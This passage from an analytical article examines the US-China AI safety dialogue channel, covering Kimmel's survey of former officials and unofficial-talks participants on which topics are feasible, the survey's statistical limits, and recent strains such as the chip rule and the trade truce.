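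The chip rule is the only evidence of how the sponsors handle this conflict. Bessent's department wrote the restrictions, and within days he was in Shenzhen presenting AI safety as a shared interest. He kept the two subjects separate, at least in public. It is less clear that He Lifeng could do the same if Beijing responded more forcefully to the next round of restrictions.

### Thirteen experts

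In 2026, Kimmel polled two groups to find out which subjects could survive these tensions. One was seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that an official dialogue could make real progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

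Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

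When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics stood out: AI models that could help make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, controls on models to prevent biological misuse, risks from non-state groups, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. He says the first three stood out because the two sides can discuss them technically and their interests mostly align. The functionalist and mutual-interest explanations both fit that pattern, and the survey cannot distinguish between them.

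So few answers can support only weak conclusions. If the seven officials were a random sample of people like them, and their ratings of a topic had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.9 points either way, on a scale only 4 points wide. The two groups' averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points on a topic for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The order of the leading topics could easily have been different if Kimmel had asked one or two different people.

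The sample was not random either. Kimmel found his participants through his own contacts and referrals, and the first group contained no Chinese officials. People who have sat through failed negotiations may be too pessimistic, and people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably think that talking helps. The survey also measured expectations, and on most of these topics no official working group has yet succeeded or failed. Its most useful finding is probably the gap in optimism between the two groups, because the same group was more optimistic on almost every topic.

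### No serious test so far

No serious crisis has tested the channel. Since September the two governments have quarrelled over the chip rule, and Jensen Huang has resigned as head of Nvidia, the American chip company, over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Bessent says the affair did not come up when the presidents met. On 30 November Washington warned American companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations. China's Commerce Ministry replied angrily the next day and also attacked the limits on remote computing, but 蕭's account in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* mentions no threat against the AI channel.

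These are ordinary strains between rivals during a truce. None resembles the embassy bombing, the collision near Hainan or the Taiwan visit of 2022. Neither government has announced that an AI accident in one country damaged the other, so there has been no known occasion to send a warning.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The truce's end date matters more for the four explanations, because while the truce lasts, the AI channel can survive just because trade officials keep meeting. If the truce collapsed and the two sides still warned each other about AI incidents, that would be the first real evidence of insulation.
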